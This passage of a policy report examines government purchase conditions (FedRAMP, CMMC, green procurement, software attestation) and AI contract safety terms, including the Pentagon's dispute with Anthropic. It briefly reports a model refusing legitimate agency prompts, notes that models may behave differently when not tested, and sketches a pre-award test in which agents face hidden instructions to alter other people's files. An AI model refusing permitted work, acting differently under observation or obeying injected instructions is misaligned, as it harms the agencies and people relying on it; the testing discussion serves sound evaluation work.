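Microsoft hired and paid the outside assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share confidentially any concerns they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in official reports, so it evidently didn't fully trust those reports.

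This looks like the leniency that economic models predict when an assessor depends on its client. But Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and says it had open discussions with everyone involved. Coalfire did not respond to ProPublica's questions. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation, so being too lenient did carry a risk for the firm.

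The GCC High review also weakens the argument, based on Coalfire's later account of FedRAMP's comments, that little is lost when reviewers stop worrying about documents. The document missing from that review would have shown whether the encryption worked as it should.

Assessors can also be deceived. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from outside assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. The employee has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which faces no charges, says it brought the matter to the government itself.

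#### A product too widely used to reject

Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, and many did, which was a further problem for the reviewers that better assessors wouldn't have solved. Defense contractors adopted it too, and some began to worry that using it put them out of compliance with their contracts. By late 2024, refusing to authorize it would have disrupted the Justice Department, other agencies and part of the defense industry. The reviewers gave this in their summary as a reason to authorize the product with conditions, and FedRAMP attached a report warning agencies of unknown risks. A lack of resources also played a part, according to a later ProPublica article.

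A purchase condition depends on the buyer's willingness to reject the supplier. The Pentagon can replace a supplier of brackets fairly easily, but by 2024 the government couldn't easily replace Microsoft's GCC High. Microsoft therefore had less to fear from failing the FedRAMP review than a small company would have. The Justice Department was the first agency to approve the product, so it also had a stake in the result, and its chief information officer pressed FedRAMP to finish. She joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company says her hiring had nothing to do with the authorization.

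Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High, although the Justice Department barred non-citizens from such work. The security plan Microsoft gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers. Microsoft says it told officials about them in other ways before 2020, and it has since ended the practice. According to a Justice Department employee, officials there learned of the arrangement from journalists, not from FedRAMP or the outside assessment.

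ProPublica chose this case because it was troubling, and much of the account rests on former officials and internal documents. It doesn't show that the missing diagrams led to a break-in. In 2023, Chinese hackers did break into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government service that FedRAMP had authorized. The investigation also mentions a wider problem. Around 2020, GAO found that agencies' own reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP authorized many of the products anyway.

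The General Services Administration says FedRAMP's oversight is now stronger. It also told ProPublica that agencies are responsible for judging a service's security, and that FedRAMP only has to make sure they have the information they need. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to make these judgments, and that FedRAMP was down to about two dozen employees. If neither FedRAMP nor the agency examines the evidence closely, the government is relying on the supplier and the assessor the supplier pays.

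### Whether anyone checks green promises

Green contracts seldom produce both a supplier's figure and an inspector's figure to compare. Under the US recycled-content program, the supplier certifies the percentage itself. To check a claim that paper is 30 percent recycled, an inspector would have to trace the mill's purchases of waste paper and match them to what it sold. The federal records that Chiappinelli and colleagues used identify only the product category, so they can't replace such an inspection.

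The CO2 Performance Ladder has a stronger check, because an outside body must certify the company's carbon management. The check is weaker when a company wins a tender by promising to get certified later. Ryu and colleagues found that some winners of Ladder tenders still had no certificate two years later. Some may have broken their promise, but others may have submitted a declaration for the single project, which the rules allow.

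Buyers could produce that count from their own files. They know which bidders received a price advantage, what level each one promised and when it was due. They would need to add whether the firm reached the level and, if it didn't, whether it paid a penalty. If certification and the work behind it cost a builder €100,000, and buyers checked one promise in four, the penalty for a broken promise would have to exceed €400,000 before keeping the promise was cheaper. If buyers checked every promise, a penalty above €100,000 would be enough.

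## Requirements that governments suspended or dropped

Penalties and inspections influence a supplier only if it expects the requirement to last. If the government might drop a purchase condition before the supplier bids, the participation rule becomes

q × p × V > C

where q is the chance that the buyer will still enforce the condition. Suppose a small defense firm is sure of work that would earn it $160,000, and certification costs $105,000. If the requirement is certain to take effect, certifying leaves the firm $55,000 better off than losing the work. If there is an even chance that the government will drop it, the certificate is worth only $80,000 on average, because without the requirement the firm could do the same work uncertified. The firm should certify only if it thinks the requirement has at least a 66 percent chance of surviving.

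Firms that delay compliance in the hope of a postponement can also help cause one. If most suppliers delay, few are ready at the deadline, and the buyer has to either turn away companies it needs or move the date.

### CMMC's two restarts

Congress called for a defense cybersecurity framework in the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act. The Pentagon's first version of CMMC had five levels and required an outside assessment at each one. An interim rule took effect on November 30, 2020, but within a year the department announced a simpler three-level design that let more firms assess themselves. It also said it would keep CMMC out of contracts until it wrote new rules, so companies that had hurried to prepare gained no immediate advantage.

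The new rules took almost four years. The department proposed the program rule in December 2023 and published the final version on October 15, 2024 (Federal Register, 2025). It proposed a separate rule, needed to put CMMC into contracts, in August 2024 and finalized it in September 2025. Phase 1, with its self-assessments, began that November.

Even then, the program rule anticipated a CMMC clause in every contract involving CUI from Phase 1 onward, but the contracting rule let program offices decide case by case for three years whether to include one. The lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, take this as a sign that the department may have doubted whether suppliers could fully comply. DefenseScoop reports that years of delay and misconceptions about the program led some suppliers to put off acting.

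Assessors and contractors invested in certification once the dates looked firm. The Cyber AB counted more than 1,100 certified assessors in August 2026, up from GAO's count of 633 the previous December. About 2,000 contractors had earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025, but they were only about 2 percent of the 100,000 companies that the Pentagon expected to need one. The assessor shortage explains part of the gap, but some firms were probably also waiting to see whether the deadline would hold.

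In March 2026, GAO found that the department's plans covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy. The plans did not adequately address external problems, such as a lack of private assessors. Officials planned to use waivers if these problems arose, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program. The department agreed to document the risks and plan for them.

Four months later it suspended Phase 2. CSIS thinks going ahead might have required many waivers to avoid disrupting weapons purchases. The suspension had much the same effect as waiving the outside assessment for every supplier.

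### What stopped and what stayed in force

Suppliers had complained about the cost of CMMC for years, but the announcement of its suspension on July 13, 2026 still surprised the industry. Emil Sayegh, who runs the compliance firm CyberSheath, called it "definitely a surprise" in Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026). On the day of the announcement, the department had not yet told The Cyber AB, its accreditation body.

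The suspension removed outside checks but did not change the security requirements. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, which accompanied the order, says the contract clause on protecting defense information remains in effect.

| Part of the program | Status after July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|
| The 110 requirements for CUI | In force |
| Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, with annual affirmations | In force |
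| 180-day limit for closing permitted gaps at Level 2 | In force |
| Government inspections of selected contractors | Continuing |
| Outside assessments at Level 2 | Suspended |
| Government assessments for Level 3 certificates | Suspended |
| CMMC waivers | None during the review |

Ramish and Prince report that the department told program offices to remove any requirement for an outside assessment from open calls for bids as soon as practicable. Contracting officers were to remove it from existing contracts before the next option period or during the next routine modification. New contracts could require only a self-assessment, though program managers could still ask for other security measures that the law allows.

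Ramish and Prince point out that CMMC had added outside verification to the older system and sharply limited how many requirements a contractor could leave for later. The suspension affects only verification, so a contractor still has to affirm nearly full compliance, but in most cases nobody will check. They warn that the risk of a fraud case may increase because the government now relies more heavily on what each company says about itself.

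The head of one IT service provider told Alspach (2026, *CMMC*) that the "knee-jerk reaction" among affected companies was to think they no longer had to comply. A partial suspension can therefore weaken the requirements it leaves in force.

It is also unclear whether the department could legally order the suspension by memo. McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, argue that the suspension deserves review and may not survive in court under new case law. An agency normally has to change a regulation through the same public process used to write it. The department could reply that its contracting rule already let program offices decide whether to use CMMC during the rollout. This seems a stronger defense for new contracts, where the offices had a choice, than for a blanket order forbidding them to require outside assessments.

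### The Pentagon's reasons and the replies

The department argued mainly that CMMC limited the supply of contractors. In the suspension memo, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industrial base quickly. Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, said that burdensome security rules had locked out startups and small manufacturers (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Davies also cited the shortage of assessors.

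The SBA said Phase 2 would have sent more than 120,000 small businesses into a "cost-prohibitive system." Davies told reporters that, according to SBA data, later phases could cost smaller companies more than $7 billion a year.

Another explanation for the halt is that many firms had never met the existing requirements. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* says that difficulty meeting them was probably part of the motive. If the program had worked as intended, outside assessments would have exposed those firms and made them ineligible for some contracts, which could have threatened the supply of parts.

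The Cyber AB, which depends on the program it was defending, argued the opposite, writing that self-assessment had "proven to be a failed methodology," even with the threat of fraud suits. It also thought the government couldn't build a large enough inspection force of its own, so private assessors were the only practical option. The audits and fraud settlements support the claim that self-assessment missed serious gaps, though they don't show how often.

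The Cyber AB's more persuasive evidence came from its own experience. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government inspection that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest inside the company, where IT staff who report a gap to their managers may be admitting to their own poor work. A machine shop with one part-time IT contractor will probably assess itself no more reliably than an organization that oversees assessors did.

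Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, also opposed loosening the standard. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), she accepted the case for improving the standard but thought this was the wrong time to relax it.

Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* reports that Congress was considering a different remedy, a $50 million grant program proposed for the fiscal 2027 defense bill to help small and nontraditional contractors pay for outside assessments. At the Pentagon's estimate of $104,670 for an assessment and its affirmations, the grants would cover the full cost for about 480 firms, or about 1,600 if they paid only the assessor's fee of about $31,000. Either figure is a tiny fraction of the companies that would need an assessment, so grants on this scale could not have replaced the pause.

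### What the reform task force has proposed

The task force held its first meeting on July 16 and planned to publish a report at the end of its 60-day review in mid-September. The department gave some indication of its direction in its request for comments, where it asked companies about "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities," according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. The suspension memo called for replacing "prohibitive, third-party compliance models."

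That September, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Davies said staff were still reading more than 10,000 pages of responses. Davies also made two criticisms of CMMC unrelated to cost: it checks a company's security at one point in time, while threats change constantly, and it protects data without making a factory's production machinery any harder to attack.

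Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither supports self-assessment. A company that assesses itself every three years also checks at only one point in time, and with less scrutiny. The 110 requirements still in force also focus on data. FedRAMP's 20x route, in which suppliers run automated checks, shows what a more continuous approach might look like, but most of those suppliers still need an outside assessor.

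The task force's October list of possible steps, which Federal News Network reported, included clearer guidance and CUI marking. According to Hive Systems, it also included different deadlines for closing some gaps and a move to Revision 3 of the NIST standard. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. As of October 30, these were still options, and there was no new deadline.

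The same reporting raised doubts about the reasons for the pause. Most of the costs that companies complained about come from meeting the 110 requirements, whether or not an outsider checks. The pause saves a firm only the cost of an outside assessment, unless the firm responds by ignoring the requirements.

Ramish and Prince note that a government-wide rule proposed in June 2026 would also require Revision 3. A company that built its systems and documents around Revision 2 would then have to revise them, even if the outside assessment never returned. For a supplier deciding how much to invest, a changing standard has some of the same effect as an uncertain deadline.

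### Firms that certified early

The suspension immediately deprived the roughly 2,000 certified contractors of exclusive access to contracts that would have required a certificate under Phase 2. Rivals with an acceptable self-assessment can now compete for the same work, and a certified firm that included the cost of its assessment in its bid may lose to them on price.

Davies tried to reassure these companies that their spending was "not money that is spent in vain." That is truer of working login controls, which still protect the company's files and remain mandatory, than of outside assessments. The assessment fee mainly buys proof of compliance, which is worth less when the buyer can no longer ask for it.

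Main contractors can still require certification from their suppliers. Ramish and Prince note that the suspension memo didn't explain how to remove assessment requirements from subcontracts, so a supplier may still have to give its customer a certificate that the Pentagon no longer requires. Main contractors also remain responsible for the information they share, which gives them a reason to demand Level 2 as a precaution. Redspin's survey is consistent with continued private demand, but it didn't measure whether certified firms won more work.

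A certificate may also have some legal value, because a company can cite the outside assessment as evidence of good faith if the government later accuses it of knowingly making a false claim. The assessment would help less if the company had misled the assessor or let its safeguards lapse.

How much early certifiers lose depends largely on how long the pause lasts. Certificates are valid for three years, so those issued before the suspension will all expire by July 2029. After the 2021 restart, the department took four years to get CMMC into contracts. If it took that long again, they would all expire before the requirement came back. A narrower restart in 2027 would leave many of them with a year or two of use.

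The Cyber AB asked the department to preserve the value of existing certificates and let assessments continue while it writes new rules. It warned that the assessment industry would not survive another long hiatus. The industry has an obvious interest in this outcome, but so does the department. If it lets the first certificates expire worthless and later brings back outside assessments, suppliers and assessors will have good reason to wait longer before taking part.

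Researchers could measure the lost advantage by comparing certified firms' share of new contracts and subcontracts before and after July 2026 with that of similar firms that had only assessed themselves. If the certified firms kept gaining subcontracts but lost their advantage in direct bids, that would suggest main contractors were still requiring certification.

### The secure-software attestation form

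A cheaper requirement had a similar history. In 2020, the US government learned that attackers had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that several federal agencies had installed. President Biden responded with an order on cybersecurity in May 2021. In September 2022, OMB issued memorandum M-22-18, which told agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed secure development practices.

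The standard form didn't appear until March 2024. A company's chief executive or an authorized employee signed it to attest that the company built its software in a protected environment, kept track of where its code came from and checked for vulnerabilities. The company could submit an accredited outside assessment instead. A company that couldn't attest to everything could give the agency a plan for closing the gaps. Agencies had to collect the forms for critical software by June 2024 and for other covered software by September.

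In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stronger version in which companies would submit supporting evidence and the government would check it. President Trump removed those provisions in June. On January 23, 2026, OMB memorandum M-26-05 withdrew the government-wide requirement, about 16 months after it had fully taken effect. OMB argued that the policy was burdensome and unproven, put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and kept agencies from tailoring their requirements. Agencies can still choose to use the form.

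Companies that had signed the form probably lost less than defense firms that had paid for CMMC assessments, because signing costs little and secure development also protects private customers. But leaving the choice to each agency creates a new burden, because a company that sells to ten agencies could face ten different requests. FedRAMP was set up to avoid this duplication. The company may also wait to see what each agency asks for before investing in any common form of proof.

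OMB's complaint about compliance was at least about effectiveness. The form produced only paperwork if companies signed it without changing how they worked. Testing this would require comparing vulnerabilities in the same companies' software before and after they signed, and OMB offered no such evidence. The government also ended the policy before trying the version with checks, so the policy provides no evidence on whether verified attestations would have worked better.

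### The retreat from green purchasing orders

Federal green purchasing requirements were shorter-lived where they depended on presidential orders. In December 2021, Biden's Executive Order 14057 set a goal of net-zero emissions from federal procurement by 2050 and promoted construction materials made with lower emissions. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. Three weeks later, he ordered agencies to stop buying paper straws.

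Purchasing regulations lasted a little longer. A rule that took effect in May 2024 directed agencies to buy sustainable products and services to the maximum extent practicable. In 2025, the administration rewrote federal purchasing rules and cut back environmental requirements that Congress had not written into law.

A rule proposed in November 2022 would have required companies with more than $50 million a year in federal contracts to disclose their emissions and set reduction targets based on climate science. The agencies withdrew the proposal in January 2025, days before Biden left office. A contractor that had started early would have spent money preparing for a requirement that never appeared in any contract, although it might still have used the work for investors or foreign customers.

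The older recycled-content program survived because the 1976 statute requires agencies to buy designated products. A president can enforce a statute less vigorously but can't repeal it by order. That difference matters to a paper mill deciding whether to install recycling equipment that will last 20 years. Still, a basis in law doesn't protect every part of a program. Congress required the Pentagon to create a cybersecurity framework, and the department put outside assessments into formal regulations, yet it suspended the assessments with a memo.

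Executive Order 14057 also lasted only three years, a short time compared with how long suppliers take to change. In Chiappinelli and colleagues' study of US contractors, emissions relative to assets took about two years to fall after a first green contract. A supplier that won its first such contract a year into the order would have had about two years before the order ended, hardly enough time for an effect to appear.

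### Political failure and practical failure

Whether a government keeps or drops a requirement is not reliable evidence of whether the requirement works. The clearest example is the 2021 green purchasing order. The new administration revoked it within hours of taking office, along with many other climate policies, so the revocation reflects the administration's priorities and is not evidence about what the order had achieved.

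CMMC's suspension is harder to explain by a change of party. Trump's first administration created the program, the Biden administration simplified it, and Trump's second administration suspended it. A better explanation may be who bears the costs. A small manufacturer knows what an assessor charges and can call its member of Congress. Davies said every meeting on Capitol Hill included questions about CMMC. The benefit is fewer thefts of weapons drawings, but no company can identify a theft that the program prevented.

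The suspension also came four months before outside assessments were due to become a general requirement, so the department couldn't have known how well they would work at full scale. After an earlier GAO review in 2021, it had developed measures of the program's outcomes, which gave it a way to start finding out. But when officials announced the pause, they gave no results on whether certified companies were more secure.

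The department could collect that evidence during the pause, because government inspections continue and about 2,000 companies already have certificates. Inspectors could score a random sample of certified firms and a sample of self-assessed firms of similar size doing similar work against the same 110 requirements. Better-prepared companies probably certified first, so to reduce the resulting bias, inspectors could also compare each firm's current score with the one it reported before CMMC assessments began. If certified firms had improved no more than the others, the case for bringing back outside assessments would be much weaker.

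## Safety conditions in government contracts for AI

Governments already attach conditions to AI contracts, but few of them concern safety. FedRAMP and CMMC deal with *security*, which means keeping intruders away from systems and data. *Safety* means the AI system itself doesn't cause harm, whether through error, misuse or acting against its instructions. For example, a chatbot on a secure server can still recommend the wrong dose to a nurse.

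### What governments ask of AI suppliers

US rules on federal AI purchases build on two memos that OMB issued in April 2025. M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, requires an agency to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives benefits, and assess its likely effects before relying on it. M-25-22, which covers buying, requires agencies, for example, to bar suppliers from training public models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent. The agency is responsible for the safety duties, and the supplier mainly has to provide the information the agency needs.

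President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" set conditions for the model itself. It applies to large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to a user's prompt. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025, OMB's director issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how suppliers should prove that their models follow these principles. Every supplier must give the agency its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report output that violates the principles. An agency can also ask for bias test results, the standing instructions the supplier gives the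 model, or a list of changes the supplier made to comply with another government's regulations.

The agency judges these documents itself, and the memo doesn't require an outside assessor. Developers typically write a use policy and a model summary anyway, so the minimum requirements will mostly favor developers that already comply rather than change what developers do. The penalty is more serious because, under the memo, agencies should make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can terminate the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. That wording could also help prosecutors under the False Claims Act, which requires a false statement to be material.

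The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory procedures for its contracting officers that May. If OMB doesn't extend the memo, it will expire in December 2027, about 19 months after the department issued its procedures. US contractors took longer than that to respond to green contracts.

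#### The General Services Administration's draft clause

In March 2026, GSA proposed a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for AI purchases under its catalogue-style contracts, through which many agencies buy commercial products. Fox Rothschild (2026), a law firm, identified six core obligations in the draft, the first of which would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used in performing the contract. The clause would also have overridden a seller's own commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

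GSA soon postponed the clause and gave companies until April 3 to comment (GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026)). On June 17, it published a narrower version that covers contractors that process government data through LLMs (Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026)). The March draft would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose." The June version drops that license, lets contractors withhold trade secrets, and gives them a chance to fix a violation before GSA terminates the contract (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)). The clause was still a proposal on July 20 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026)).

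#### Security rules and the European clauses

The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover threats such as tampering with a model or its training data, and it must build on existing programs such as CMMC. The Pentagon has since suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

FedRAMP's priority for AI services mainly affects who can apply and when. FedRAMP reserved places for AI services in the second 20x pilot but measured them against the same kind of security indicators as other cloud services. A supplier can therefore get a chatbot certified by showing that it protects agency data, without showing that the chatbot's answers are reliable.

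The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI come closest to a safety condition. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. Public buyers can choose whether to use them. One version covers AI that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one covers other systems. In the high-risk version, the supplier promises to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight, and meet agreed levels of accuracy and robustness. The buyer has to fill in those levels, so two cities could use the same clause and demand very different performance.

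| Rule | What the supplier must show | To whom | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's April 2025 memos | Information the agency needs for its own tests; limits on use of government data | Agency | Safety of high-impact uses; data and competition |
| "Woke AI" order and M-26-04 | Documents on the model's training, testing and permitted uses | Agency | Truthfulness and political neutrality |
| GSA's June 2026 draft | Safeguards for government data in LLMs | Agency, through the main contractor | Data protection and ownership |
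| Fiscal 2026 defense act | Security measures that the Pentagon is to define | Pentagon | Security |
| FedRAMP | Security evidence, usually with an outside assessment | FedRAMP and agencies | Security |
| EU model clauses | Risk management, records, human oversight and agreed performance | Public buyer | Safety and individual rights |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the best-known dispute over AI contract terms so far, the buyer wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes.

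US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Claude received FedRAMP High authorization in June 2025, and in July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon already included the two restrictions. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two restrictions.

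On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to require "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services.

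Anthropic still refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March.

#### Each side's case

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and military commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during an operation. According to Lawfare, the government was also concerned about undisclosed guardrails in the company's products.

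Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also said AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, which weakens one part of the government's case. The company had no technical means of enforcing its usage limits, which exist only as written terms. But a model can refuse a request because of its training, without any action by the company. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A commander could reasonably worry about a similar refusal,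 though the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, which gives them a chance to find such refusals.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. Lin blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers. The government was expected to appeal.

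On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

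Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the law the appeals court considered, but it can't stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

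#### What the pressure changed

The pressure didn't make Anthropic drop its two limits. The Pentagon lost one supplier and turned to others that, by Hegseth's account, had never raised the same concerns. In the economic models, this is exclusion and selection. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune (2026)).

The dispute also shows a weakness in using contracts for safety, which is that the government can use its purchasing power to remove safeguards as well as to require them. An "any lawful use" clause penalizes a supplier for being more cautious than the law. This is less of a problem for FedRAMP and CMMC because the government wants its own data protected, whereas an agency buying AI may find the safety conditions it is responsible for enforcing inconvenient.

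### How far the earlier programs are a guide

The three earlier programs partly resemble AI purchasing. In the table, "advanced AI" means general-purpose models from the leading developers.

| Point of comparison | Earlier programs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Lists of controls, recycled content or certificate levels | Broad principles with few pass marks |
| What an inspector can observe | Mostly settings, records and materials | A sample of the model's behavior |
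| Government's share of revenue | From a tiny share to nearly all | About 0.2 percent in the case worked out here |
| Suppliers | Hundreds of cloud services; about 200,000 defense firms | A few large developers and many resellers |
| Assessors | Accredited firms, scarce under CMMC | Few specialists and no shared test method |

#### Standards and inspection

A CMMC assessor starts with 110 written requirements, but no comparable list defines a safe AI model. NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks describes a process and sets no pass mark. M-26-04 requires truthful answers without specifying how many errors are too many. Two agencies could therefore read the same documents about the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

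AI models also change faster than most things governments certify. Developers must train a new Claude model to replace the old one because they can't patch it like ordinary software. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, and an AI supplier might replace its model several times in that period.

Inspection is harder too. An assessor can look at a computer and see whether it requires a second login factor. To learn how a model behaves, an evaluator has to give it prompts and judge the responses, and the sample is always small compared with everyday use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 test cases without a failure. The evaluator can then be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000:

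0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model that fails about once in 1,000 tasks would still fail about 100 times a day if it handled 100,000 tasks a day. The calculation also holds only if the test cases resemble real work and the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

The judges in the Anthropic case raised this uncertainty at oral argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box." The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. If unpredictability is a reason to exclude one AI supplier, it is a reason to exclude all of them, and better testing is the more useful response.

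#### Revenue at stake

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon spent all of it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third, the company would take in about $50.2 billion for the year. The contract's share would be

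$100 million / $50.2 billion ≈ 0.2 percent

The agreement accounted for a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when it began. One quarter's portion of the contract, $25 million, would have been 1.8 percent of the company's $1.38 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, the same $25 million would have been 0.15 percent of quarterly revenue.

Under the participation rule, a contract this small gives a developer little reason to change a product it sells to all its customers. The US green procurement study found an effect from contracts even smaller relative to revenue, but a government that wanted to influence a leading AI developer would be unwise to count on the same result.

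The government also has more influence than the size of its direct contract suggests. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures against it, including the ban on contractors, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," and the government offered no evidence to rebut this. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly contract ceiling and 4 percent of the estimated revenue. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to sales to other customers, and Lin blocked the order that threatened those sales most broadly. A lawful purchase condition would usually put much less revenue at risk.

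#### Suppliers and assessors

The fixed costs that threaten small firms under CMMC matter little to a leading AI developer with billions in sales. The risk of exclusion is greater for the smaller companies that sell the developer's AI to the government. M-26-04 notes that agencies often buy AI through resellers or as part of a larger software product, and that what these sellers can disclose depends on whether the developer cooperates. A small reseller could lose a contract because it can't get a required document from a much larger developer.

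With only a few leading developers, the government might also find it hard to reject one, as it did with Microsoft's GCC High. The evidence from the Anthropic dispute is mixed. The Pentagon replaced most of its use of Claude within four months, much faster than it could have replaced a cloud system that held years of its files. But around the same time, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Ordinary AI services may be easier to replace than the most capable model for a particular job.

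The assessor shortage is more manageable for AI because there are few developers. If 20 models a year each needed 1,000 hours of testing, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about 13 full-time evaluators, whereas CMMC would have needed thousands of assessors. The difficulty with AI is finding people who know how to do the testing and giving them enough access to the model. FedRAMP said that even in its second 20x pilot, which tested only security, assessors were unsure how deep and how broad their tests should be.

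### A worked example: testing an AI agent before award

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to read applications and update case files. The agency will not award the contract until an outside evaluator has tested the agent. The evaluator runs 2,000 simulated cases, some with hidden instructions to change another person's file. The agent passes if it takes an unauthorized action in no more than 20 cases, or 1 percent.

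#### When suppliers would improve their agents

Suppose one supplier's agent takes unauthorized actions in 4 percent of cases, and fixing it would cost $3 million. The contract would bring in $20 million in profit before that cost, and the supplier has a one-in-four chance of winning it if the agent passes the test. The expected profit before paying for the fix is $5 million, so the supplier makes the fix. It wouldn't if the fix cost $6 million, unless other agencies accepted the same test result or private customers also wanted a safer agent.

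Private customers benefit only if the supplier improves the product they buy. FedRAMP suppliers often built separate government editions, and Anthropic has a separate government line, Claude Gov, so an improvement made for this test might never reach the public. Government editions might also lack some of the commercial product's safeguards. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

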